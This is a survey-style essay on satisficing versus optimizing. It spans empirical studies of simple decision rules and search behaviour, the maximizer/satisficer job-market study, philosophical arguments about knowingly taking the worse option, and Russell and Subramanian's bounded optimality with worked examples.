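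The first pattern seems fairly common. Şimşek examined 51 data sets on subjects such as house prices and professors' salaries. In half of them, a linear model and a rule that used only the first attribute to tell two options apart agreed in 90% of comparisons.

### Were the rivals strong enough?

Critics can object that some of the complex methods were easy to beat. Ordinary regression has little protection against noise in a small sample, so beating it is weak evidence that a simple rule would beat the best available model. The later studies of recency (2018) and delta-inference (2019) partly address this objection. They included regularized regression, which shrinks the estimated weights to make them less sensitive to noise, and the simple rules still predicted better, especially in small samples.

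The amount of data matters more. Şimşek and Buckmann compared simple rules with statistical methods on 63 data sets and found that the simple rules did well when there was little data but lost their advantage as the samples grew. This fits the bakery example. A company with millions of customer records has less reason to rely on a rule of thumb than one with a few hundred.

A rule can also give a piece of information partial weight instead of using it fully or ignoring it. With five days of data, the bakery owner can move each shop's forecast 29% of the way from the shared average toward the shop's own average, which reduces the error to 12.9, compared with 14 and 20 for using either average alone. With 20 days, she should move it 62% of the way, for an error of 4.0. The right mixture always beats either average alone here, so the success of a rule that ignores information doesn't show that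 ignoring it is best.

But to calculate the right mixture, the owner needs to know how much the shops really differ. Artinger and colleagues make this point in defense of simple rules, arguing that an agent that knew enough to balance bias and variance perfectly would no longer face uncertainty. In practice, statisticians estimate the mixture from the data, which often works well if future cases resemble past ones. Both this estimate and a threshold fitted to past data are less reliable when the world is changing.

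Another concern is that Gigerenzer, a leading advocate of simple rules, coauthored the survey and worked on the tests of take-the-best and delta-inference and on the study of 60 data sets. The 2008 study of repeat customers carries extra weight because its authors expected the opposite result. The machine-learning models in these comparisons are also several years old. A newer model that has already learned from many other data sets has less to estimate from a small sample, and we can't tell from these tests how a threshold rule would compare with it.

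Simple rules can also look better than they are because people remember the successful ones. Artinger and colleagues praise the historian Allan Lichtman's "Keys to the White House", a list of 13 yes-or-no questions that predicts defeat for the party in power if six or more answers go against it. They credit it with correctly predicting every presidential election from 1984 to 2020. In 2024, Lichtman used it to wrongly predict a win for Kamala Harris. Because presidential elections happen only every four years, even a long run of correct predictions is a small sample.

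Some of the best evidence shows simple rules matching optimization, not beating it. Jung and colleagues built simple scoring rules for bail decisions that were as accurate as complex machine-learning models and easier to use and understand. They derived the rules from a large data set with a statistical technique, so the people applying the rules didn't have to do the optimization themselves.

### People who settle

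In Caplin and colleagues' experiment, students searched for the largest of several sums of money. They were making decisions under risk, because the instructions included a graph of how likely each amount was. Their results depended heavily on how hard the task was. With ten amounts and three additions or subtractions in each, they missed the best amount 7% of the time and lost an average of $0.41 a round. With 40 amounts and seven operations in each, they missed it 65% of the time and lost an average of $7.12.

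In the experiment by Caplin and colleagues, a fixed aspiration level accounted for about 86% of students' decisions to stop or continue when the sums were easy and 78% when they were hard, compared with 50% for guessing. Students who found a large amount at once stopped early, and those who kept finding small ones went on for longer, so they were not simply stopping after a certain time. Arithmetic mistakes did not explain the results either, because students almost always switched from a smaller amount to a larger one.

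In the ordinary version of the task, the students stopped at about $10 when there were ten easy sums and at about $16 when there were 40. By the equation for the reservation value, these stopping points make sense if the effort of checking another sum is worth about 32 cents in the first case and about 6 cents in the second, yet the sums were equally hard. The students stopped at lower amounts when the sums were harder, as they should, though the paper's introduction states the opposite.

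Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eye movements during choices under time pressure and found a similar mixture. People were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at, and their decisions to stop looking combined features of optimal search and satisficing. Practice may also help, since Artinger and colleagues cite several studies in which people who could learn from experience came close to the best stopping rule.

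### Better paid and less satisfied

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually can't observe people's aspiration levels, so they ask them how they make choices. *Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (Schwartz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) introduced a questionnaire called the Maximization Scale. In seven samples, people with high scores tended to be less happy, less optimistic and less satisfied with their lives, and more prone to regret and depression.

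Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2006), used 11 items from this scale to study the job market. They recruited 548 final-year students at 11 colleges and universities in the fall of 2001, before most had found jobs, and surveyed them again in February and May. They split the students at the median score and called the upper half maximizers and the lower half satisficers.

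| | Maximizers | Satisficers |
|---|---|---|
| Average starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the accepted offer (1 to 9) | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Negative feelings at the start of the search (1 to 9) | 5.54 | 4.81 |
| Negative feelings at the end (1 to 9) | 4.50 | 3.91 |

The maximizers' salaries were 20% higher, but men and students at top universities had higher maximizing scores and also earned more. After Iyengar and colleagues controlled for these differences and for age, grades and field of study, each extra point on the maximizing scale was associated with another $2,630 in salary. The two groups probably differed by a little under two points, which would make the adjusted gap roughly $4,500, or 12%. The salary analysis included only about 125 students.

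Part of the maximizers' salary advantage was associated with greater use of outside help and comparisons, such as career services, company rankings, family advice and how their classmates were doing. The advantage doesn't seem to have come from a longer search, although a simple account of aspiration levels would suggest that it did. Maximizers planned to apply for more jobs, at least outside the top universities, but their maximizing scores didn't significantly predict how many interviews or offers they got.

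Iyengar and colleagues found that maximizers were less satisfied than satisficers even at the same salary, and the difference remained after the researchers took into account how students had felt at the start. Maximizers fantasized more about other jobs and more often wished they had pursued more options, and both tendencies together statistically accounted for the difference in satisfaction. But the researchers measured satisfaction with an offer, before most students had begun the job. They also didn't measure working conditions or ask about colleagues, so some satisficers may have accepted less money for a job that was better in other ways.

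The students filled in the scale before they accepted jobs, so the jobs can't have caused their scores. But something else, such as ambition, family expectations or a tendency to worry, could have caused both the scores and the differences in pay and satisfaction. To find out whether trying to get the best job raises pay and lowers satisfaction, researchers would have to change how some students search and compare them with the rest. The study doesn't show that a particular student would be happier, or poorer, if she settled sooner.

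It is also unclear what the scale measures. In one item, people report whether they keep checking other radio stations when they are fairly satisfied with the current one, which is close to Simon's distinction. In another, they report whether they have trouble finding clothes they really love. Someone who buys the first acceptable shirt may still agree with the second item because she is hard to please or dislikes shopping. If a scale counts such dissatisfaction as maximizing, its scores will tend to predict dissatisfaction with other things, including jobs.

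The students' answers to the 11 items were only loosely related, with a reliability of 0.6, where 1 is perfect. Low reliability can come from random error, which usually makes correlations look weaker than they are. But it can also mean that the items measure several traits, in which case one trait could explain the higher salaries and another the unhappiness. *Maximizers versus satisficers* points to habits that often accompany maximizing, such as comparing oneself with people who are better off and dwelling on what might have been, though a person could want the best without having these habits.

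*Maximizing as a predictor of job satisfaction and performance* compared three maximizing scales and found that none predicted job outcomes such as satisfaction, performance, income and intention to quit particularly well compared with the measures organizational researchers normally use. None of these scales records whether a person set an aspiration level, how high it was or when the search stopped. Two job seekers could both take the first offer that meets their standard, $60,000 for one and $35,000 for the other, yet a questionnaire about wanting the best might classify the one with the higher standard as a maximizer.

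## Can it be rational to pass up a better option that costs nothing more?

A job seeker who takes the first good-enough offer is easy to defend, because she doesn't know what the next employer would pay, and finding out takes time and might gain her nothing. It is much harder to defend an agent that has two offers, knows which is better and takes the worse one.

Few philosophers object to stopping a search early when searching takes time, effort or money. They disagree about knowingly taking the worse option, as in an example from *Rationality within Reason* (Schmidtz, 1992). A woman selling her house receives two offers at the same time, one of $200,000 and one of $210,000. Suppose she regards anything above $190,000 as good enough, and the buyers are equally reliable and ask for the same terms. Can it be rational for her to take the $200,000?

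### Slote's moderate seller

The American philosopher Michael Slote is the best-known defender of passing up the better option, first in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1985), a pair of lectures, and again in the book *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). One of his examples is a home seller who asks only a fair price, although he could probably get more. The seller does this because he thinks a fair price is good enough, not because he worries that the house won't sell or is too rich to care about extra money.

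This seller only fails to look for more, which economists already allowed. Slote points out that Simon never went further. In 1959, Simon wrote that a firm with several options above its aspiration level will choose the best one it knows of. Slote wanted to show that a rational person can also turn down a better option that is freely available. Someone who is neither hungry nor full may refuse a free snack even though she knows she would enjoy it. A fairy-tale hero with one wish may ask for enough money to live comfortably even though he knows he could ask for a fortune.

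In another version of the house sale, the seller has a firm bid, and the buyer doesn't expect an answer for several days. Waiting is free and might bring a better offer, but the seller accepts at once. If the bid is $200,000 and there is a 10% chance that someone will offer $210,000 in the meantime, not waiting costs him $1,000 on average.

Yet Slote says in a footnote that a seller who would be content with $80,000 has no need to refuse a firm offer of $90,000. Holding out for more can look like "grubbing", but accepting a higher offer doesn't. The seller may also need the money one day, whereas the fairy-tale hero knows that he never will. This concession makes the hasty seller harder to defend. If an extra $10,000 is worth taking when it is offered, a free chance of getting it should be worth something too, and waiting a few days to answer a letter hardly counts as grubbing.

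### Is there a reason to take less?

The main objection, which the philosopher Philip Pettit raised in 1984, is that the woman with two offers has a reason to take the $200,000, since it is good enough, but no reason to take it over the $210,000. Schmidtz similarly argues that because both offers are satisfactory, being satisfactory can't be a reason to choose one over the other, while the extra $10,000 is a reason to choose the higher offer.

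Slote replies that people don't always need a reason to prefer what they choose. He had read that the British politician Arthur Balfour once spent twenty minutes trying to decide which of two staircases to take to a party, when he should have just picked one. But this reply works only when the options are equally good, or when finding the better one isn't worth the trouble. Schmidtz describes a commuter who grabs any blouse from her closet because she is late for a train. She can sensibly choose on impulse, but the home seller already knows which offer is higher.

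Slote also replies that a moderate person has a reason to take less, because the larger amount is much more than she needs. To show that lack of need can be a reason, he asks why many people who could have two free copies of the morning paper take only one, even when a second would be no trouble. A critic could answer that lack of need only breaks ties, as it does here, where the second copy makes nobody better or worse off. Slote finds it implausible that a reason could break ties but never outweigh a gain in well-being. Even if he is right, it follows only that lack of need can outweigh some gains, and $10,000 may not be one of them.

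Much of this dispute depends on what "better" means. If the seller prefers a modest sum to a large one, she isn't passing up anything better by her own standards when she takes the $200,000. Slote resists this conclusion by comparing moderation with self-sacrifice. A person who dies to save others may do what he most wants to do, but he still gives up his own good. Slote argues that the seller can likewise choose what she wants and still end up worse off than she could have been.

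The comparison shows only that people can rationally choose what is worse for themselves, not what they like less all things considered. A maximizer's utility function can cover everything the agent cares about, including modesty and other people's lives. Byron's *Introduction* to a collection of essays on satisficing gives the example of someone who has a bottle of Zinfandel and a bottle of Shiraz, and prefers the Zinfandel. If that preference already reflects all his reasons, it is puzzling how the Shiraz being satisfactory could make it rational to open the Shiraz.

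In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker distinguishes two kinds of people who knowingly take less. One wants as much as possible but has a competing reason to take less, such as a promise to sell to a neighbor. The other aims for enough, and not as a means to anything else. Tucker reserves the word "satisficing" for the second, and finds that nearly all the arguments for satisficing, including Slote's, support only the first person's choice. He also thinks the main objections to satisficing fail, so he calls the result a stalemate.

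As Tucker reconstructs it, Pettit's objection depends on two premises. The first is that a better option always gives the agent some reason to choose it, and the second is that only a competing reason can justify choosing something else. The seller could deny the first premise and say that money beyond $190,000 gives her no reason to choose the higher offer. But then her choices fit a utility function that is flat above $190,000, so the two offers tie. She can take either one, but it is no longer clear in what sense she rates the $210,000 as better.

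### Settling for less of one thing to get more of another

Schmidtz defends satisficing, but he does not defend choosing the worse of two known options. He distinguishes local optimizing, which is making one part of life go as well as possible, from global optimizing, which is making life as a whole go as well as possible. Someone who spends every weekend for a year looking for the perfect house may find a better house but make her life as a whole worse. With an aspiration level for the house, she can stop looking once she finds one that meets it and turn to her children, her health or her work.

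An aspiration level can also save a shopper from calculating when to stop comparing brands of toothpaste. To find the best moment, she would need to know how likely she is to find a better brand, and collecting that information may take more effort than it is worth. Schmidtz suspects that an aspiration level works best when people know exactly what they want. One of his colleagues listed the features he wanted in a house and decided to buy the first one with at least 85% of them. He bought the first house he saw, which scored 85%, and stayed there.

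On this account, the seller's decision depends on how much time and effort she would need to get the extra $10,000. If she has only the $200,000 offer and would need two more months of viewings to get a higher one, she may do better to sell now and get on with her life. If she already has both offers, taking the lower one saves no effort, so Schmidtz would have her take the $210,000. Slote complains that constant optimizers are anxious and lack spontaneity. Schmidtz replies that these problems are a reason to stop optimizing small things, because stopping makes life as a whole go better.

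Schmidtz does allow that a rational person may have to pass up something better when no option is best. In an example he borrows from John Pollock, an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves every day forever. Whichever day he drinks it, the next day would have been better, but if he always waits, he never drinks it. It is therefore rational to pick some day, even though he can't justify choosing it over the next. Someone choosing between two offers for a house doesn't face this problem, because one price is higher.

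Byron (1998), in *Satisficing and optimality*, questions whether satisficing is a separate kind of rationality. On a common view, reason is instrumental, meaning it finds the means to whatever ends a person already has. Byron argues that this view can't consistently allow a person to choose merely satisfactory means.

If the seller's only end is money, the $210,000 offer serves it better at no extra cost, and an instrumental theory gives her no reason to take the $200,000. If the lower offer serves some other end, such as keeping her promise to a neighbor, it may be the best choice for her ends taken together. In both cases, the verdict depends on which offer is best overall, not on her aspiration level. Slote notes in *Two Views of Satisficing* (2009) that many economists and philosophers agree that satisficing makes sense only as part of some larger attempt to optimize.

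This argument convincingly explains why satisficing is justified, but it doesn't make satisficing and optimizing the same procedure. A satisficer stops searching because a house is good enough, while an optimizer who counts search costs stops because the expected gain from looking further no longer covers them. They might buy the same house, but as Schmidtz stresses, they need different information to do so, and the satisficer needs much less.

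A defender of Slote could also reject the instrumental view and say that moderation is a virtue whether or not it serves the person's other ends. But satisficing is not the same as moderation. Schmidtz points out that someone who will settle for nothing less than a million dollars by age thirty is a satisficer with immoderate wants, while a person of simple tastes may choose the best of the few things she cares about.

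### A sensible rule and a bad booking

Even if the seller should take the higher offer, people who follow a good-enough rule will sometimes pass up a better option that costs nothing more. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of a woman booking a hotel room for a conference. She wants a three-star hotel or better that serves a continental breakfast, charges under $150 and is no more than five miles away. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all four conditions.

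Her rule doesn't count differences beyond the level, so a room for $149 is as acceptable as one for $1. It also doesn't count anything she hasn't set a level for, such as a rewards program. As with any set of separate levels, doing well on one doesn't make up for missing another, so a room without breakfast fails even if the savings would buy the best breakfast in town.

As a result, she may turn down an excellent $100 room with a generous rewards program because it is six miles away, and book a barely acceptable one for just under $150. If she saw the two rooms side by side, she would probably change her mind. The rule may still be a sensible way to book hotels. Thorstad calls this the problem of rational irrationality, because a rational way of deciding seems to produce an irrational act.

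One solution, which goes back to Simon, is to judge an act by the thinking that led to it, so the booking was sensible if the rule behind it was. Thorstad objects that this standard is too lenient, using a well-known puzzle as an example. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Trusting quick answers may be a good policy, since checking them all would take a lot of effort, but that doesn't make this answer reasonable. People often withdraw such answers when they see the mistake.

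Another solution is to lower the standard, so that any good-enough act counts as rational. Thorstad rejects this too, because it would allow a home seller to turn down free money. Even a seller who has no use for it could give it to charity.

Thorstad's own solution is to judge the rule and the act separately, and to hold each to the standard of being the best available. The effort of deciding counts when she chooses a rule, but it makes no difference to which room is better. Suppose the woman values her time at $30 an hour. Her rule takes ten minutes, while comparing every room would take two hours, so the rule saves her $55. If the best room is worth $40 more to her on average than the one she books, she is $15 better off with the rule. Booking the worse of two rooms she has already looked at is still a mistake, but it is the kind of mistake that a good rule will sometimes produce. (How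 she should choose the rule, and how much effort to put into that, is a further problem.)

This explains the hotel booking better than it would explain taking the $200,000. A home seller who gets one offer at a time may do well with the rule "take the first offer above $190,000". But once she has two offers, "take the higher one" is just as easy to follow and earns her $10,000 more. In that situation, the lower offer is a bad choice, and so is the rule that leads to it.

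### When benefits outweigh costs

Some engineers have tried to define "good enough" without an aspiration level. Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002), in *Satisficing Equilibria*, complain that such levels are arbitrary. To set one that is both ambitious and realizable, an agent may first have to find out what the best option is, which is the work satisficing was supposed to avoid. They propose two conditions instead:

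1. The option's benefits at least make up for its costs.
2. No other option gives more benefit without costing more, or costs less without giving less benefit.

If the home seller's costs are the same whichever offer she accepts, both offers can meet the first condition. The second condition rules out the $200,000 offer because the other offer gives her more at the same cost. Together, the two conditions avoid Pettit's objection here only because the second compares the offers with each other.

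Goodrich, Stirling and Boer (1999) made the comparison optional in an earlier paper, *Satisficing Revisited*. Their example is a driver who stays behind a slow car on a nearly empty road. Passing would be better, but following still gets the driver to the destination in an acceptable time, so they think the driver doesn't have to pass. Staying behind is reasonable for a driver who hasn't noticed the chance to pass, since watching for it takes attention. But a driver who has noticed it, and agrees that passing is better in every respect, has no more reason to stay behind than the seller has to take the lower price.

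Pettit's objection can still apply when an agent uses both conditions. Suppose the seller would pay $10,000 in fees and repairs if she took the lower offer and $13,000 if she took the higher one. Both offers bring in far more than they cost. The higher one brings in more but also costs more, so neither rules out the other, and the seller may take either. But she would keep $7,000 more by choosing the higher offer. If she can compare benefits with costs in dollars, she can also subtract the costs and see which offer leaves her with more.

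Stirling and colleagues turn the first condition into a formula. Each option u gets a score for how well it achieves the goal, p_S(u), and a score for how much it uses up, p_R(u). Each set of scores adds up to 1 over all the options. An option is good enough if

p_S(u) ≥ b × p_R(u),

where b, which they call boldness, is higher for an agent that cares more about saving resources. If the scores are proportional to dollars, the seller's offers come out as follows.

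| | Lower offer | Higher offer |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $200,000 | $210,000 |
| Fees and repairs | $10,000 | $13,000 |
| Money left | $190,000 | $197,000 |
| Share of benefits, p_S | 0.488 | 0.512 |
| Share of costs, p_R | 0.435 | 0.565 |
| Good enough if b = 1? | yes | no |

With b = 1, the seller must take the offer that leaves her with less. The higher offer fails because its costs are 30% higher and its benefits only 5% higher, although the benefits are much larger than the costs in dollars. It passes if she lowers b to 0.9, and a designer could also choose different scales for the scores. So the arbitrary choice that Stirling and colleagues complain about remains, but it is now a choice of b and the scales instead of the aspiration level.

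The formula has an advantage over an aspiration level in that at least one option always passes if b is at most 1. If every option failed, the sum of the benefit scores would be less than b times the sum of the cost scores. Since both sums equal 1, b would have to be greater than 1. But this guarantee also applies when all the options are terrible. If the only offers for the house were $1 and $2, at least one would be "good enough", unless the designer listed keeping the house as an option.

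### Taking the best acceptable option

A designer can avoid Pettit's objection by having the agent take the best acceptable option it knows about, as Simon's firm does. The agent then never takes the $200,000 when it knows it could have the $210,000. It still saves effort, because it stops searching once it has found something good enough.

If a satisficer takes the best option from the first batch that contains an acceptable one, how much it differs from a maximizer depends on the size of the batch. Suppose the values of options are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the aspiration level is 0.8. An agent that sees one option at a time gets 0.90 on average. With batches of ten it averages 0.93, and with batches of a hundred it averages 0.99. With batches of a hundred, lowering the aspiration level to 0.5 makes almost no difference. An agent that can list and score thousands of options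 with almost no effort will therefore act much like a maximizer, whatever its aspiration level.

A designer who doesn't want this can give the agent other goals that compete with a higher score, or have it choose at random among the acceptable options. The random choice will sometimes score lower than another available option, but Thorstad's distinction between rules and acts suggests how to defend it. The designer can judge the rule of choosing at random by their own goals, which may include things the agent's score leaves out.

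## When is a satisficing agent the best its machine could run?

Thorstad's distinction between rules and acts has a close parallel in computer science, where a designer chooses a program and the program chooses the actions. A chess program that stops searching once it finds a decent move may be better than one that searches for the best move and runs out of time. A program is bounded optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine, and this is the standard that matters to the designer.

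### From the best action to the best program

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) compares this standard with three others. Perfect rationality requires an agent to take the action with the highest expected utility at every moment, given what it has observed so far. No real machine can do this except in trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time and the environment can change in the meantime.

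An agent is calculatively rational if it finds the action that would have been best when it started thinking, however long that takes. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end of the game is calculatively rational, but Russell and Subramanian note that it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

An agent with metalevel rationality also chooses what to think about. For each decision, it does the calculations that lead to the best result after subtracting a penalty for the time they take. Such a chess program would examine only the lines worth examining, but identifying them can be harder than choosing the move.

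Bounded optimality applies to the program, not to each action or calculation. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) explains that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one must do as well as any other. He thinks it makes no sense to ask which action is rational for a limited agent, because that amounts to asking what the agent should do if it can't work out what it should do.

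In the formal definition, M is the machine, L is the set of programs it can run, and p(E) is the probability that the agent will find itself in environment E. If U(l, M, E) is the utility of everything that happens when program l runs on machine M in environment E, the program's value is

V(l, M) = Σ p(E) × U(l, M, E), summed over all environments.

A program is bounded optimal if no other program in L has a higher value. The designer chooses U, and the program doesn't have to represent U or use it in calculations, so a program that only compares options with an aspiration level can be bounded optimal.

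A best program always exists, but it can be hard to find. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with eight megabytes of memory, which can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the highest expected score in chess tournaments, but nobody knows which. Which program is best also depends on the machine and the opponents, so a program that is bounded optimal on one computer may not be on a faster one.

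### A machine that sorts mail

Russell and Subramanian found the best program for a much simpler machine, which sorts letters into bins by zip code. It has to sort each letter before the next one arrives, and letters arrive at irregular intervals. In their simulation, the machine could use 40 neural networks that took from 1 to 40 seconds to run. A network that took t seconds read the zip code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is about 59% for one second and 93% for three.

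A machine with a single network has to compromise between accuracy and the risk of not finishing in time. If the machine has two networks, it can run the fast one first and then the slower one. When the next letter arrives, it uses the most accurate answer it has, or rejects the letter if it has none.

The calculated optimal sequence and the best single network both performed best when a letter arrived about every ten seconds. At that rate, the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware, and its advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable.

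If the machine knows exactly when the next letter will arrive, it should run the most accurate network that can finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second reduces its score by c, it should run the network with the highest accuracy after subtracting c times its running time. With this time penalty, an agent that uses an aspiration level can sometimes do just as well.

### The right level for an easy problem and a hard one

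Suppose an agent gradually improves a solution, whose quality after time t is 1 − e^(−kt). The number k is higher for easier problems. Each unit of time costs c, so the net result of stopping at time t is

1 − e^(−kt) − ct.

The agent should stop when further improvement no longer covers its cost, which happens when ke^(−kt) = c. The quality at that point is 1 − c/k, so this is the best aspiration level. (If c is at least as large as k, the agent shouldn't start.)

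If the agent stops at quality a, its net result is a + (c/k) × ln(1 − a). The table shows the net results for an easy problem (k = 1) and a hard one (k = 0.2), with 0.1 subtracted for each unit of time (c = 0.1).

| Aspiration level | Time, easy problem | Net result, easy problem | Time, hard problem | Net result, hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 3.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.58 | 6.0 | 0.10 |
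| 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.67 | 11.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.53 | 23.0 | −1.31 |
| 1 | never stops | no limit to the loss | never stops | no limit to the loss |

On the easy problem, a satisficer with a level of 0.9 does as well as any program that works on the solution in this way and decides when to stop. It doesn't need to know k or c. A satisficer can therefore be bounded optimal if someone has given it the right level.

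On the hard problem, the same level makes the agent work five times as long and leaves it worse off than if it had done nothing. The right level there is 0.5, which would be too low for the easy problem.

If half the agent's problems are easy and half are hard, and it can't tell them apart in advance, the best single level is 0.7. That level nets 0.34 on average, compared with 0.21 for a level of 0.9. An agent that could tell the problems apart and use the right level for each kind would net 0.41.

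If the machine can run only programs with one fixed level, the program with a level of 0.7 is bounded optimal by definition. This result depends as much on the machine's limits as on satisficing, because a slightly more capable machine could do better.

### A level or a clock

A machine with a clock could ignore quality and stop after a fixed time. With the same mixture of problems, the best time limit is about 2.5 units. It nets 0.406 on average, almost as much as the 0.412 the agent would get if it knew how hard each problem was.

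The time limit works well because the agent should spend fairly similar amounts of time on the two problems, 2.3 units on the easy one and 3.5 on the hard one. The quality it should accept differs much more, and an aspiration level makes the agent work longest on the problems where its work achieves least.

The opposite is true in the earlier search through uniform offers, which cost 0.02 each to look at. The best aspiration level nets 0.80 there, while an agent that always looks at a fixed number of offers and takes the best nets at most about 0.74, by looking at six. Slow progress in that search is just bad luck, but in the example with two kinds of problem it is a sign that the problem is hard and more work won't help much.

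Russell and Subramanian similarly object that research on satisficing allowed "no structural variation" in the agent's design, though they acknowledge that researchers had calculated the best aspiration level for certain problems. The researchers compared satisficers with other satisficers and didn't consider whether a different kind of program would do better.

Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, complains that researchers who recommend simple heuristics define a satisfactory outcome too loosely for a designer to know which heuristic is better. The formula 1 − c/k resolves this problem for one simple type of task, but it doesn't resolve Russell and Subramanian's objection, because stopping by the clock works better than even the best fixed level when problems vary.

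A program could also monitor how fast its solution is improving and stop when the improvement per unit of time falls to c. In this example, it would stop at the right moment on both kinds of problem, and it would net 0.41 if monitoring took no time. But many real solutions improve in jumps. A program searching for a proof may seem to make no progress until it finds one, so this rule could make it stop too soon.

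### Almost the best, given a faster machine

It is rarely possible to prove that a program is exactly the best one for a machine. Computer scientists have a similar problem when they compare algorithms, and they usually ignore differences that a machine with a fixed speed advantage could make up for. Russell and Subramanian use the same idea to define asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has this property if there are constants s and n₀ such that

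V*(l, sM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀. Here n measures the complexity of the environment, V* is a program's value in the worst environment of that complexity, and sM is the same machine running s times as fast. So a program qualifies if a machine four times as fast would let it match any rival, however complex the environment gets. It doesn't qualify if the speedup it needs keeps growing with complexity. Another version of the definition uses the average environment instead of the worst.

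With this looser standard, one program can work for many different deadlines. It runs whatever is best for a deadline of one second, then whatever is best for two seconds, then four, eight, and so on. It keeps the best answer it has found.

A fixed speedup is enough for the universal program to match a rival that acts at time T. The program can do so once it finishes the run for the first deadline that is at least T. That deadline is less than 2T, and all the deadlines up to and including it add up to less than 4T, so a machine four times as fast will finish these runs before time T.

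Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If a deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten seconds, one of the best programs runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one, so it has an answer of quality 0.5 after 7 seconds. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program runs the 2-second procedure twice and then the 7-second one, and has an answer of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds.

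But if there is a penalty for time taken instead of a deadline, the universal program needs a rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level, equal to the quality that the best program for that penalty would reach. The universal program stops at the first answer that meets this level, no later than the best program would have stopped. Russell and Subramanian prove that the universal program is asymptotically bounded optimal for any time penalty, if its aspiration level suits that penalty.

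This result strongly favors satisficing, but setting a suitable level requires knowing how good an answer the best program would produce, and the level has to change with the cost of time. On the easy problem above, for instance, raising the cost of time from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the right level from 0.9 to 0.5. If the program receives a signal at the deadline, it doesn't need a level, because it can use the best answer it has at that point.

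### Why checking for the best can make a solution worse

An agent might try to avoid choosing a level by searching until it can prove that its solution is the best. Programs that guarantee the shortest route through a network or the fewest moves in a puzzle work this way. Finding the best solution and proving that none is better can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

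Hansson and Mayer argue in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (2013, but dating from the late 1980s) that such a guarantee is usually not worth having. They imagine a general who needs a battle plan. One colonel can produce a brilliant plan in three days, and another a riskier one in three hours. The general would prefer the brilliant plan if both were already available, but has to choose a colonel before either plan exists, and should choose the quick one if time is short enough.

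Hansson and Mayer also describe a paradox that arises when a solution is worth less the longer it takes to find. The best possible search would then go straight to the shortest path, but it couldn't show that no shorter path exists, because it wouldn't have examined any others. Checking the other paths would take time and make the solution worth less. So a program can't get the best possible result and also prove that it has done so, unless it had the answer beforehand.

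The argument works, but its ideal search happens to guess right at every step, which no program can count on doing. Bounded optimality requires only that a program do best on average. The paradox allows this, although it rules out a guarantee that each solution is the best possible after counting the time spent on it.

Hansson and Mayer experimented with the Eight Puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 grid. Their search program, Minimin, looks a fixed number of moves ahead and then makes one move toward the most promising position. They built a model to predict how Minimin would perform depending on how far ahead it looked, and combined this model with the preferences of an imaginary user who would be about equally happy with a 20-move solution after eight minutes and a 93-move solution after four.

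In tests on 1,000 puzzles at each level of difficulty, the model picked the best search depth 88.3% of the time and was off by no more than one move 95.4% of the time. Even its worst choices reduced the user's utility by less than 0.1%. Several depths must therefore have been almost equally good, so a rough model was enough for this puzzle. It is less clear how well the approach would work on problems where a small mistake greatly reduces utility.

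Hansson and Mayer suggest that a more flexible program should decide before each move how long to search, continuing until further search is worth less than committing to a move. This applies the logic of the reservation value to thinking. The program might make a poor move immediately because more search is unlikely to improve it, or keep thinking about a good one because a much better move seems close. An agent with a fixed aspiration level would do neither. But estimating what further search is worth requires more calculation, which also takes time.

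### Choosing a level takes work too

The economist John Conlisk described this difficulty in 1996, as Das reports. Suppose an agent faces a problem P. If thinking uses resources, the agent should solve a larger problem, F(P), which includes the resources used in thinking about P. But thinking about F(P) also uses resources, so the agent should solve F(F(P)), and so on without end. Most researchers who take these resources into account stop at F(P) and assume that this is good enough.

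The regress applies to aspiration levels too. In the example with easy and hard problems, an agent that can choose the right level for each problem nets 0.07 more on average than one that always uses a level of 0.7. Each unit of time reduces the net result by 0.1, so finding out which kind of problem it faces is worthwhile only if this takes less than about 0.7 units of time. If it takes a full unit, the agent should use a level of 0.7 every time. But to decide whether to test, the agent has to know how long the test would take and how much it would gain, and finding this out also takes time.

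One reply is that the agent doesn't have to choose its own level, because a designer can calculate it once, before the agent starts work. If the calculation takes the equivalent of 1,000 units of utility and the agent then solves a million problems, the loss is only 0.001 units per problem. Das agrees that it makes more sense for the designer to do one big optimization than for the agent to do one every time it acts.

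This reply works best for agents that face many similar problems, because an agent built for a single decision can't spread the effort over later ones. Russell and Subramanian note that bounded optimality and metalevel rationality are the same thing in that case.

The designer also has to be able to do the calculation. For the mail sorter, the number of steps grows roughly as n²L, where n is the number of networks and L is their total running time. With 40 networks and a total of 820 seconds, that is about 1.3 million steps, which a computer can do almost instantly. But no designer can search all the programs that fit in eight megabytes. Das says the burden of being rational has only moved to the designer. In practice, the regress ends because the designer stops looking too, usually without proof that the program is the best.

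Evolution may have partly fitted human thinking to the limits of the brain. Lieder (2020), in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, recalls that the discovery of cognitive biases in the 1970s made people question whether humans are rational. Russell says that many researchers now see such mistakes as what to expect from a program well designed for the brain's limits. An Edge essay on bounded optimality also describes human thinking as finely tuned to limited resources.

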